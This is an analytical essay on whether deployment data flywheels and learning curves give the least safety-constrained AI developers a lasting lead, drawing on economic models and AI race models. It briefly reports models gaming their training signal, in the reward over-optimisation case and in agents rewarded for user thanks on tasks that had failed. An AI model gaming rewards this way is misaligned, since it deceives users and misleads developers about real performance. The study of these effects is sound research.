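# Do deployment data flywheels reward the AI developers with the fewest safety constraints?

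## What the claim says and how to measure it

A data flywheel is a loop in which use of a product yields data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) gives the example of Google Maps, where more drivers lead to better traffic predictions, which bring in more drivers. Developers of AI chatbots and agents also get data from their users, who rate answers, keep or discard suggested edits, send follow-up messages and run into failures. Deployment feedback is what a developer learns from this use.

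Business schools teach the flywheel as a strategy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Kartik Hosanagar of the Wharton School told an audience in spring 2026 that a lasting edge in AI comes from a product whose users continuously generate signals for improving it. He argued that a stock of data is not enough, citing BloombergGPT, a model trained on Bloomberg's financial data. It beat the general-purpose GPT-3 on finance tasks but fell behind GPT-3's successors within a year.

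The same reasoning applies to safety constraints, which are limits on release, permitted uses, customers, data collection or training that a developer accepts, or has to accept, to reduce harm. Many of these limits reduce use. If use is what makes AI systems better, limits that reduce it also slow the developer down, and the lead passes to whoever accepts the fewest. The argument applies to states as well as companies.

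### Two developers and one loop

Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day. The permissive developer starts selling its model immediately, to anyone and for almost any purpose, and keeps the conversations for training. The constrained developer tests its model for six months, then admits only vetted customers and blocks the riskier uses. By the time the constrained developer has its first thousand users, the permissive one may have retrained its model several times on failures from conversations with millions of users. "Permissive" and "constrained" are relative terms, and they are meaningful only for a named constraint, because a developer can be strict about who gets access and relaxed about what it stores.

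Meta has published an unusually full account of such a loop. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, follow fifteen versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deploys a version and logs the conversations. Filters remove material that breaks privacy or safety rules, and a sampling step discards near-duplicates. Trained annotators compare or rewrite the model's replies, and Meta uses their choices to train reward models, which score how much people are likely to prefer a given reply. Those scores guide the training of the next version. Meta then runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users either the new version or the old one for a week and comparing the results. (A faster variant, online reinforcement learning, repeatedly updates a model in service with users' reactions as the reward.)

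Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly how often people used the characters at all) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them once they did). But mass use doesn't explain all of the model's improvement. Meta took its main reward from the annotators, because signals from users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The model had also improved before the launch, mostly through internal testing. Between the third and seventh versions, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its replies to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. A developer with more safety constraints could have made that earlier progress too.

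### Four conditions

For the permissive developer to pull ahead through the flywheel, four things have to be true together:

1. Permissiveness brings it more useful feedback.
2. The feedback raises the capability of its models.
3. The developer keeps the gain.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of the harm that results.

Any of them can fail while the other three hold. More use does not necessarily produce much more useful feedback. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes what NVIDIA's engineers got from 1,224 ratings of an in-house chatbot with about 800 weekly users. Of the 495 negative ratings, they traced 26 to questions that the system had sent to the wrong component and estimated that about 16 more came from badly rephrased queries. They put the other 453, which they had not linked to either fault, in a residual category.

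Feedback can also make a model worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work through simulated tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one set-up, the judge was a program that read users' reactions and counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models collapsed. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the agent had done the task, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, and a large developer can build better filters. But no filter on users' reactions can detect failures that the users didn't notice, and that problem probably grows as agents take on work that their users cannot check.

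Whether a developer keeps the gain depends on what rivals can copy or obtain elsewhere. For the condition on harm, it matters who bears the harm. It may come back to the developer as lawsuits, lost customers or a forced withdrawal, or it may fall on outsiders. If it falls on outsiders, permissiveness can benefit the developer and still leave everyone else worse off. Harm can also hurt rivals. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that a series of "rogue AI" incidents heightened companies' fears about the latest models in general, and that firms were looking to depend less on the leading developers as a group.

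### What different constraints do to feedback

Limits on users or uses reduce the volume and variety of feedback. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of its most capable systems, shows Claude Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners in November 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available. The loss of feedback may be smaller than the list suggests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the earlier pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in the restricted-access version. Anthropic could therefore learn about most uses from the general public, and mainly lacked feedback on the uses blocked in the public version.

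Delay only postpones feedback, and how much that sets a developer back depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Some delays are short. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on 12 June 2026, citing the US government, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

Privacy limits reduce what the developer can store or train on without restricting use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company won't keep prompts or answers after processing a request, and will train on business data only if the customer opts in. But *The great personal data training pipeline* (Wall, 2026) points out that OpenAI may train on consumers' chats, and that Anthropic does so when the user has the setting switched on. Wall, who writes for a company that sells a competing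 assistant, adds that employees paste work documents into their personal accounts, which makes some business data available for training anyway.

A developer can also limit what it rewards, which affects what the model learns more than how much data the developer collects. Such a limit need not make the product worse. Meta fitted the twelfth version of its model too closely to the reward model. The new replies scored higher than the old ones in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, but depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Meta then capped that rate at 65%, and engagement rose again. Meta did this to improve product quality, but a developer that, for safety reasons, doesn't reward flattery might see the same result.

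Monitoring for misuse can increase the data a developer holds. Serious misuse may involve many sessions and accounts, so a developer that deletes everything immediately cannot see the pattern. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic began keeping conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days for this reason. Forrester describes the purposes as catching new kinds of attack and reducing false alarms in the safeguards. Anthropic says that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, so the extra data improve the safeguards but do not directly improve the model's other abilities. Many customers still objected. Anthropic then designed an option that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and sends alerts to the customer's staff, and OpenAI previewed a system that gives OpenAI's staff only the category and severity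 of suspected misuse. When customers choose these options, monitoring adds little to the developer's data. The number of safety constraints a developer has is therefore a poor guide to how much feedback it receives.

### The learning curve

How much a loss of feedback matters depends on how fast quality rises with experience. Economists and engineers describe this with a learning curve, which relates accumulated experience to cost or quality. The usual form goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production by T. P. Wright:

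c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is accumulated experience, such as the number of aircraft built so far, c(x) is the cost of a unit at x, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the steepness. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32 it is 20%, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives for Wright's aircraft. With b = 0.10 it is about 7%. Halving the cost takes about nine times the experience when b = 0.32 and 1,024 times when b = 0.10.

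The AI version of this curve replaces cost with error and aircraft with training data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language, images and speech on slices of the same data sets, each about twice the size of the last. Error fell along a power law in every field, with b between 0.07 and 0.35, so each doubling of the data cut error by about 5% to 22%. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

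Those data sets were not deployment feedback, and curves for data on user behaviour look flatter. *LUMOS* (2025) reports b = 0.048 for a model that predicts what users will do next, which means error falls by about 3.3% each time the data doubles. At that rate, halving the error would take almost two million times as much data. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) found that raw behavioural data added little beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of history. Both papers concern predicting behaviour, which is quite different from teaching a model to write software, so they are only a warning about diminishing returns.

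The simple formula also leaves out two features of real curves. Hestness and colleagues found that more data cannot reduce error below a floor (the irreducible error), and a leader near that floor gains almost nothing from extra data. Some learning also starts slowly. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed group gave AI agents 134 long tasks with detailed feedback and found that average performance followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of working time. On such a curve, an actor in the steep middle gains more from the next doubling than one near the top.

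The choice of measure matters as much as the exponent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such laws predict technical scores, not value to users. It cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical gains had matched the predictions. A small gain in a technical score can also matter a lot to users. *Is knowledge power?*, an article by Hagiu and Wright for the consultancy Oxera, gives the example of driver assistance. Going from 90% accuracy to 99.99% takes a great deal of extra driving and looks like a small gain on a chart, but it may determine whether anyone can safely use the product.

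### Who keeps the gain

Appropriability is the degree to which a developer keeps the benefit of its own experience. Spillover is the part of its learning that also benefits its rivals. A simple way to include both in the learning curve is to define a developer's effective experience as its own experience, x, plus a fraction s of its rival's. When s is 0, a developer learns nothing from its rival's experience, and when s is 1, both learn equally from everything either one does, even if one is much more cautious.

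Hagiu and Wright name several things that raise s or have the same effect. Competitors can copy a visible improvement, such as a new feature, without the data behind it. They find it much harder to copy one hidden in a company's internal processes, such as a call centre's way of matching staff to difficult calls. AI developers can also copy improvements through distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of another.

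Substitutes for user data also narrow the lead. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each customer's voice, which favoured the company with the most customers, until models trained on existing databases let many firms offer the service. In AI, some of the most productive loops need no customers. Hosanagar's strongest case is software, where a program can run tests on the model's code and use the results as the reward. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) also calls its method a data flywheel, but the data are the model's own attempts at operating a computer, which help train the next version. A constrained developer can run such a loop before releasing anything.

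### Data, revenue and lock-in

Wide deployment also brings benefits that don't come from learning but are easy to mistake for it. One is revenue, which buys computing power and researchers. Business customers who forbid training on their data still pay, so a developer can improve quickly with money from sales that add nothing to its flywheel. Some people doubt that developers learn nothing from these customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned companies in July 2026 that they "pay for intelligence twice", with money and with the knowledge they reveal, and Forlini quotes security specialists who suspect that developers can learn from customers without training on their data. However, Microsoft competes for the same customers, and neither remark shows that such learning has taken place.

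Another benefit is keeping customers, whether they stay because they trust the brand or because leaving is troublesome. Data can help with this. Hagiu and Wright distinguish across-user learning, in which one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from within-user learning, in which they improve it only for that customer, as when a thermostat learns a household's habits. Within-user learning makes it harder to switch to a rival, but it gives no advantage in winning new customers and does not make the underlying model more capable. Lock-in also has limits. The companies in Forlini's account were turning to open models they could run themselves, even though this meant giving up some performance and convenience.

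The distinction affects how much a safety constraint hurts a developer. A ban on training with customers' conversations hurts a developer whose lead depends on feedback but has little effect on one whose lead depends on revenue, while a six-month delay hurts both.

### What kinds of evidence can settle it

A falling curve does not prove that experience caused the fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studied 51 products and technologies and found that forecasts based on accumulated production did about as well as forecasts based on time alone. This is because a power law in experience and an exponential trend in time give the same line when accumulated production grows at a steady percentage rate, as it did for many of the products. Research spending, economies of scale and cheaper inputs may also contribute to the fall,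 and lower prices can themselves increase production by raising sales. When an AI developer's users and computing budget grow together, it is similarly hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

Better evidence comes from cases in which someone varied the data and held the rest still, though such experiments are usually short and seldom include a competitor. The main kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish:

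| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | The assumptions under which a lead in data lasts | Whether AI markets fit those assumptions |
| Models and laboratory games of races | When competitors have reason to give up caution | How much speed caution really costs |
| Learning curves from factories | Typical learning rates, and how much rivals learned | Whether experience or something else lowered costs |
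| Experiments that vary the amount of user data | The effect of data on quality | Whether rivals could match the gain by other means |
| A/B tests of AI products | Whether a newly trained version does better on the chosen measure | Whether that measure reflects capability |
| Histories of driverless cars and of states | How permissive and cautious actors fared over years, harm included | Which of their many differences mattered |
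| Studies of copying between AI developers | How long a lead survives | How much of the lead came from deployment |
| Comparisons of today's leading AI developers | Whether the least constrained are in front | Why, with so few developers to compare |

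## Economic models of firms that learn from their customers

In the 1950s, Robert Solow and others built growth models in which technology improved simply with time. In *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos recounts how Kenneth Arrow objected in 1962 that projecting such a trend was "basically a confession of ignorance". Arrow made progress depend on experience instead. He cited, among other cases, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by close to 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

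Arrow also concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems rather than by repeating old ones. If that holds for AI developers, they may learn less from ten million routine questions than from a few thousand unfamiliar ones. Having fewer safety constraints would then help a developer mainly when it brings in problems that a stricter developer never sees.

### Selling below cost in order to learn

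*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models competition between firms with learning curves and allows learning to spill over between them. Learning also changes the price a firm should charge. A monopolist that ignores the future expands until the revenue from one more unit equals the current cost of making it. According to a summary of Spence's result in 李's *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, a Japanese article on learning and competition, if a monopolist that learns values future profits as much as present ones and knows future demand and costs, it should instead expand until that revenue equals the lower unit cost it will have reached by the end of its planning period.

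Suppose, for example, that a firm will make 16 units in all. One extra sale, whenever it happens, moves every later unit one step down the learning curve, so the firm's total cost rises only by the cost of a seventeenth unit. With a learning rate of 20%, that unit costs about 40% as much as the first. The firm may therefore gain by selling its first units for much less than they cost to make.

A developer that relaxes a safety constraint to get more use makes a similar investment. It accepts a higher expected cost of harm now to gain experience that will benefit it later. A constrained developer with enough money can instead lower its price to win back some of the use, and therefore the experience, that it gives up. Spillover weakens the case for both methods, because rivals also benefit from some of what a firm learns at a loss.

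### When a small lead grows

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, asked whether the leading firm tends to stay ahead. In their model, two firms sell somewhat different products to buyers who arrive one at a time and whose tastes the firms cannot predict exactly. Each sale moves the seller down its learning curve and keeps the rival from moving down its own. This gives a firm two reasons to set a low price, which Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, call the advantage-building and advantage-denying motives.

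Cabral and Riordan define two kinds of dominance. Under *increasing dominance*, the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. Under *increasing increasing dominance*, the leader's chance of winning the next sale also rises with the size of its lead, so a small lead tends to grow. They prove that both hold when firms give the future either very little weight or almost as much weight as the present.

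Between these extremes, neither kind of dominance is guaranteed. Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which a firm learns everything it can from two sales and neither kind occurs. A lead can shrink because a firm near the bottom of its learning curve has little left to gain from another sale, while the firm behind has a lot to gain and may cut its price further to win the sale.

Cabral and Riordan also found that when a lead does reinforce itself, the ability to learn leaves both firms worse off, although society as a whole benefits. The firms compete so hard for early sales that they give up more than they gain from learning. A developer could therefore be right that feedback compounds and still lose money by pursuing it.

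Competition becomes harsher if the loser can go out of business. Besanko and colleagues computed outcomes for a wide range of market conditions and found that very low prices followed by weaker competition were common and did not require extreme assumptions. The same conditions often allowed a second outcome with much milder pricing. Which outcome occurs depends on what the firms expect. If they believe that aggressive pricing will drive a rival out, they price aggressively enough to do so. Belief in the data flywheel could work the same way, since developers who are convinced that the least cautious will win may give up caution even when the underlying economics don't require it.

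Customers may gain or lose when a rival leaves the market. Cabral and Riordan (1997), in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, point out that the survivor is a monopolist but has lower costs because it has learned faster. They also show that a price below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a firm is trying to push its rival out.

### Hagiu and Wright's model

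In classic learning-curve models, a firm's costs fall with experience. In Hagiu and Wright's model (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2023), data instead make the product more valuable to customers. An incumbent, I, competes with an entrant, E, over an unlimited number of periods. Each firm's product has a basic value v, independent of data, plus an extra value f(N), where N is the number of past periods in which the firm has served the market. The function f can have almost any shape but never falls. In each period the firms set prices, and all customers buy from whichever firm offers the better deal. Both firms multiply next period's profits by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if they are patient.

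Hagiu and Wright proved that the entrant wins the market, and keeps it, if

v(E) − v(I) ≥ F(I) − F(E)

where, for each firm,

F = (1 − δ) · [f(N) + δ·f(N+1) + δ²·f(N+2) + …]

F is a weighted average of what the firm's data will add to its product now and in every later period if it wins from now on, with nearer periods weighted more heavily. The right-hand side of the condition is the incumbent's competitive advantage from data, and the entrant needs a basic product that is better by at least that much.

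In an invented example, data add 10 to the value of the incumbent's product, and the incumbent has nothing more to learn. The entrant has no data, but each period of sales adds 4 to the value of its product, up to a total of 16. The basic products are equally good. With δ = 0.9, F is 10 for the incumbent and about 12.4 for the entrant, so the entrant takes the whole market even though its product is worth 10 less today. It charges a low price at first and recovers the money later. With δ = 0.5, the entrant's F is only 3.75, and the incumbent keeps the market unless the entrant's basic product is better by 6.25.

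In the model, a developer with less data can therefore overtake one with more if it has more left to learn and is able to wait. The loop is then self-reinforcing, because a developer that wins one period also wins every later one, more easily each time.

Hagiu and Wright also found that the winner is always the firm that creates more total value, including the value of everything it will learn in future. This outcome is efficient, but only for the firms and their customers. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, so a developer's win could count as efficient even if its product made society worse off.

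The result also depends on firms being able to compete on price. If both products had to be free, customers would compare only what the products offer today, and the entrant in the example, however patient, would need a basic product that was better by 10. Free chatbots come close to this case, although a developer can still subsidise its users with more generous usage limits or access to a more expensive model. A lead in data is probably safer where all products are free than where rivals can undercut each other.

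In the model, extra learning by the winner leaves customers no better off and sometimes worse off. The winner has to beat only what the loser offers, and as the gap widens, the loser stops subsidising customers to win them back.

### How the shape of learning changes the contest

Hagiu and Wright studied S-shaped learning, in which the first data add no value, later data add value at a steady rate, and data beyond some point again add none. While both firms are still on the first flat stretch, the advantage depends on how far each firm is from the point where its data start to add value, rather than on how many customers it has had. An entrant whose algorithm needs less data to start learning may be ahead of an incumbent with many more customers.

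The same technical advance can therefore help either the incumbent or the entrant. Suppose both firms have the same learning curve and the incumbent is further along it. If neither has reached the rising part, an advance that brings both closer to it favours the incumbent, because the incumbent's gains arrive sooner. If both are already on the rising part, an advance that brings both closer to the end favours the entrant, because the incumbent has less time to benefit from its lead. More efficient training methods could strengthen a leading developer's position in a new field, such as operating a computer, and erode its lead in an old one, such as answering simple questions.

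In their article for Oxera, Hagiu and Wright compare two learning curves that reach the same total value, one rising steadily and the other rising fast and then levelling off. The steady curve may give the leader more protection, because a newcomer on the other curve can get most of the benefit from modest use. Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now faces serious competition from ecobee and Honeywell. A leader also cannot build a lasting advantage on its data if they lose relevance quickly compared with how fast it learns from new data.

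### When customers are locked in

Customers are locked in when they stay with a product even though they would be better off with another. In Hagiu and Wright's model, learning across users does not by itself lock customers in. Past customers have already improved the product, and anyone can switch next period at no cost, so nobody needs to guess what other customers will do.

Learning within one user makes switching harder, but the condition for winning the market is the same as with learning across users. The winner earns lower profits, because customers foresee that they will become dependent on the firm and demand a lower price before they commit.

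What other customers are expected to do begins to matter under any of these conditions:

- the product improves while customers are using it, as cloud services do;
- customers pay once for a product that they will use for a long time;
- the product learns both across users and within each user.

In all of these cases, a customer wants to choose the product that others will choose, because it will improve faster. If customers expect one another to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay even though the entrant would serve them better, so the incumbent wins too often. When the product improves during use and learning has diminishing returns, the bias toward the incumbent is larger the more the entrant has left to learn.

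Hagiu and Wright calculated the size of the obstacle for two free products that start with no data. If customers' expectations favour the incumbent, the entrant's basic product has to be better by

δ × the smaller of A and W

where A is the value that learning across users adds once everyone has joined, and W is a weighted average of the value that learning within one user adds over time. If either is zero, the obstacle disappears. By this measure, an assistant that learns from everyone's conversations but remembers nothing about the individual user does not lock people in. Neither does one that remembers its user but never learns from anyone else. An assistant that does both may lock them in, and a developer that refuses to train on conversations gives up this source of lock-in along with the feedback.

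Business customers may still find it hard to leave a provider, even without a data flywheel. In slides for a talk in Toulouse, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) argued that a language model customised for one company improves as its staff use it, without any of that learning reaching the general model. He asked how easily a company could move from ChatGPT Enterprise to a rival service from Anthropic. A rule that let customers take their usage logs to a new provider might help, but those logs could also contain the old provider's data.

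Even where customers' expectations matter, data usually protect a firm less than ordinary network effects do, in which people value a service because other people use it. Hagiu's example of an ordinary network effect is Craigslist, a classified advertising website that had about 50 employees and revenues of roughly $660 million in 2021. It had no system for ratings or reviews, but buyers went there because sellers did. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) gives several reasons why data protect a firm less. A challenger can buy data more easily than it can buy customers, and a few large customers may supply all the data it needs. Most users also don't notice that other people's use improves the product, so they choose whichever product is better today. And a firm has to keep cleaning data and improving algorithms to benefit from its data, whereas Craigslist's buyers and sellers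 attract one another without its help.

### Sharing data and protecting privacy

If data give the leading firm an advantage, a government could make that firm share them. Hagiu and Wright modelled an incumbent that has learned everything it can and an entrant that has the same learning curve but is still behind. In each period there is some chance that the incumbent has to hand over its data. Once the entrant has the data, it competes harder, which is good for customers. Until then, though, it has less reason to attract customers with low prices, because it may soon get the data for free.

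Which effect is larger depends on how good the entrant's basic product is. If it is worse than the incumbent's, or only slightly better, customers gain from the rule. If it is considerably better but not quite good enough to win the market without the data, customers lose, because an entrant in this position was offering them the largest subsidy. If it is good enough to win without the data, the rule makes no difference to customers. The range in which customers lose is wider when firms learn within each user than when they learn across users. For learning across users, total welfare never falls in either case the model covers, because the data only make the entrant's product better.

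Leaks and copying may have a similar effect without any law. They narrow the permissive developer's lead and also weaken the incentive to be permissive. A developer has less reason to loosen its own rules in pursuit of feedback if it expects to obtain its rival's improvements cheaply, or if it expects rivals to copy its own.

Privacy rules can hurt the firm that is behind. Hagiu and Wright consider a rule that makes it easier for every firm's customers to keep their data private. An incumbent that has already learned all it needs loses nothing, while the entrant learns more slowly and puts less pressure on the incumbent's prices. A rule that applied only to incumbents might help the entrant instead.

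This means that the timing of a constraint on AI developers matters as well as its strictness. A company that collected data freely for years and then accepted the same limits as everyone else would keep most of its advantage. Observers could learn little from its current rules about how it had gained its lead.

How a firm uses data also matters. De Cornière and Taylor (2020), in *Data and Competition*, set out a general framework for determining when giving one firm more data strengthens or weakens competition. The framework covers uses as different as training algorithms and targeting, and can often be applied without information about demand. Unlike Hagiu and Wright's model, it does not track how a firm's data accumulate over time, so it cannot show whether a lead will grow.

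### An illustration with two developers

The learning curve makes it possible to put rough numbers on a lead. The following calculation is an illustration, with values chosen for convenience. The constrained developer has 1 unit of experience and the permissive developer has k units. With a spillover of s, effective experience is 1 + s·k for the constrained developer and k + s for the permissive one. If quality rises with effective experience to the power b, the ratio of the permissive developer's quality to the constrained developer's is

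((k + s) / (1 + s·k))^b

| Case | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3, b = 0.32 | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1 |
| k = 3, b = 0.10 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1 |
| k = 1.5, b = 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1 |

If the permissive developer has three times the experience of its rival, the learning curve is steep and there is no spillover, its product is 42% better. If half of each developer's experience reaches the other, the lead drops to 11%. With the same spillover and a flatter curve (b = 0.10), the lead is 3%. Measured values of b and s vary widely even among factories, so none of these figures is a forecast.

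The bottom row shows an incident, such as a scandal or a forced withdrawal, that halves the permissive developer's deployment from 3 units to 1.5. With a steep curve and half of the experience spilling over, the permissive developer's lead falls from 11% to 4%. The constrained developer also loses something, because less experience spills over from its rival. The calculation counts only the lost use from the incident and leaves out the harm, which models of races with a risk of disaster include.

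Spillover also limits the lead. As k grows, the ratio approaches (1/s)^b from below. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.32, the permissive developer's lead stays under 25%, even with a thousand times as much use. Without spillover, the lead has no limit, and a hundredfold advantage in experience would make the permissive developer's product more than four times as good.

The formula assumes that learning never stops. In the middle case of the top row, the two developers have effective experience of 3.5 and 2.5 units. If learning levelled off at 2.5 units, they would be equally good despite the permissive developer's extra use.

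It also treats every unit of experience as equally useful. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Elon Musk's company) whose software arranged meetings by email. Google had enormous amounts of data from Gmail and Google Calendar, but the start-up's founder said that Google had no relevant data, because none of its records showed how people respond when a software agent negotiates with them. Differences in how useful data is could favor either developer. The permissive one may have the only data on the uses that its rival blocks, or it may have three times as many conversations of a kind that both already understand, which may add little. Product design also affects how much a developer learns from each user. Hagiu noted that chatbots had become better at drawing out useful signals, for instance by asking users to choose between two answers, and a developer with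 fewer users can do that too.

Finally, the formula holds k fixed, but in a flywheel the better product attracts more customers and k grows. Leaving out this growth favours the constrained developer.

### Whether a small lead is enough

In a market where everyone buys the best product, even a lead of 4% or 11% could be decisive. The leader would get all the new customers, and therefore all the new data, which would widen its lead considerably.

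Whether this happens depends on how strongly customers respond to quality. Suppose a product whose quality is R times its rival's attracts R^m times as much new use, where a larger m means more responsive customers. The permissive developer's share of accumulated experience rises only if its advantage in new use, R^m, is greater than its existing advantage, k. Without spillover, R = k^b, so the lead grows if b·m is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less.

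With b = 0.32, m has to be above about 3.1, so a product that is 10% better must attract about 35% more use than its rival. That seems quite possible. With b = 0.10, the same product would need about 2.6 times as much use as its rival. Spillover also raises the threshold for m. For a small initial lead, the condition becomes b·m·(1 − s)/(1 + s) > 1, and with b = 0.32 and s = 0.5, a product that is 10% better must attract about 2.4 times as much use. Customers might respond that strongly if they can switch models by changing one software setting, but they are less likely to if they have contracts, habits or a preference for one model's style.

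Hagiu and Wright's model is the extreme case, in which all customers move to the better offer at once. A tiny advantage of any kind therefore decides the whole market. If feedback makes the permissive developer's product 4% better and better research makes the constrained developer's 5% better, the constrained developer can win every customer. A developer that is behind can also catch up by charging low prices, as the entrant with δ = 0.9 did. In Cabral and Riordan's model, where buyers' tastes differ, a lead makes the next sale more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

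The objection is hardest to answer when the loser cannot afford to stay in the market. Hagiu and Wright assume that competing costs nothing when a firm makes no sales, or that the firm covers its fixed costs in other markets, so the loser can always try again. A frontier AI developer has to keep paying for computing power and researchers. If a small gap in quality costs it enough revenue, it may be unable to train its next model for lack of money rather than lack of feedback, and the gap then becomes permanent even on a flat learning curve.

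## Models and a laboratory experiment of races in which caution costs speed

Models of AI races include both competition between developers and a risk of disaster. In most of them, a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but doing so raises the risk. The precautions concern how a developer builds its AI rather than who can use it, and the models leave out feedback from users. They still help in judging the flywheel because they show how developers might behave if caution did slow them down.

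### Teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The teams differ in capability, a, which can take any value between 0 and μ with equal probability. Each team chooses a safety level, q, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds its AI first, where

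score = a − q

The winner's AI works as intended with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth e·q. In return, its AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and that happens one time in n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when e·q/μ = 1/n, so

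q = μ / (e·n)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner when teams differ widely in capability.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses q = a / (e·n − e + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, the best team chooses q = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best. If the best team chose more safety than that, the second-best would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win.

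The table shows the probability of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes these races more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. Extra teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when capability matters a great deal. If μ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race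 and Existential Risk*, found a more consistent effect among firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more of these firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk.

Competition lowers safety, but the race does not necessarily reward the least careful team. When teams know their own capability, the most capable one always wins. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner also chooses at least as much safety as any other team.

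A team that refuses to reduce safety when the others do is less likely to win. With five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses q = 0.4 and has a 20% chance of winning. If one team insists on complete safety while the others stay at 0.4, its chance falls to about 3%.

These results all depend on the size of μ, which is how much capability counts compared with what a team gains by dropping precautions. μ is an input to the model, and it could be high or low, since the learning calculation above gave anything from no lead to a large one.

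### Leaders and laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked in their draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* whether the leader or the laggard in a race is more likely to cut corners. In their model, two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At level 3, the technology is safe.

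A laggard usually waits to deploy if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning. The danger grows when such a laggard catches up, because it starts to deploy only then. A very hostile laggard with reasonably effective technology deploys immediately, since it may not get another chance. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. The leader may also deploy sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

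Making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely overall. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, neither state deploys anything when the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy when neither would have before.

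States in this model learn at the same rate whether they wait or deploy. A laggard that rushes is trying to win before the leader does. If deploying sped up learning, as it does in a data flywheel, the laggard would have another reason to rush.

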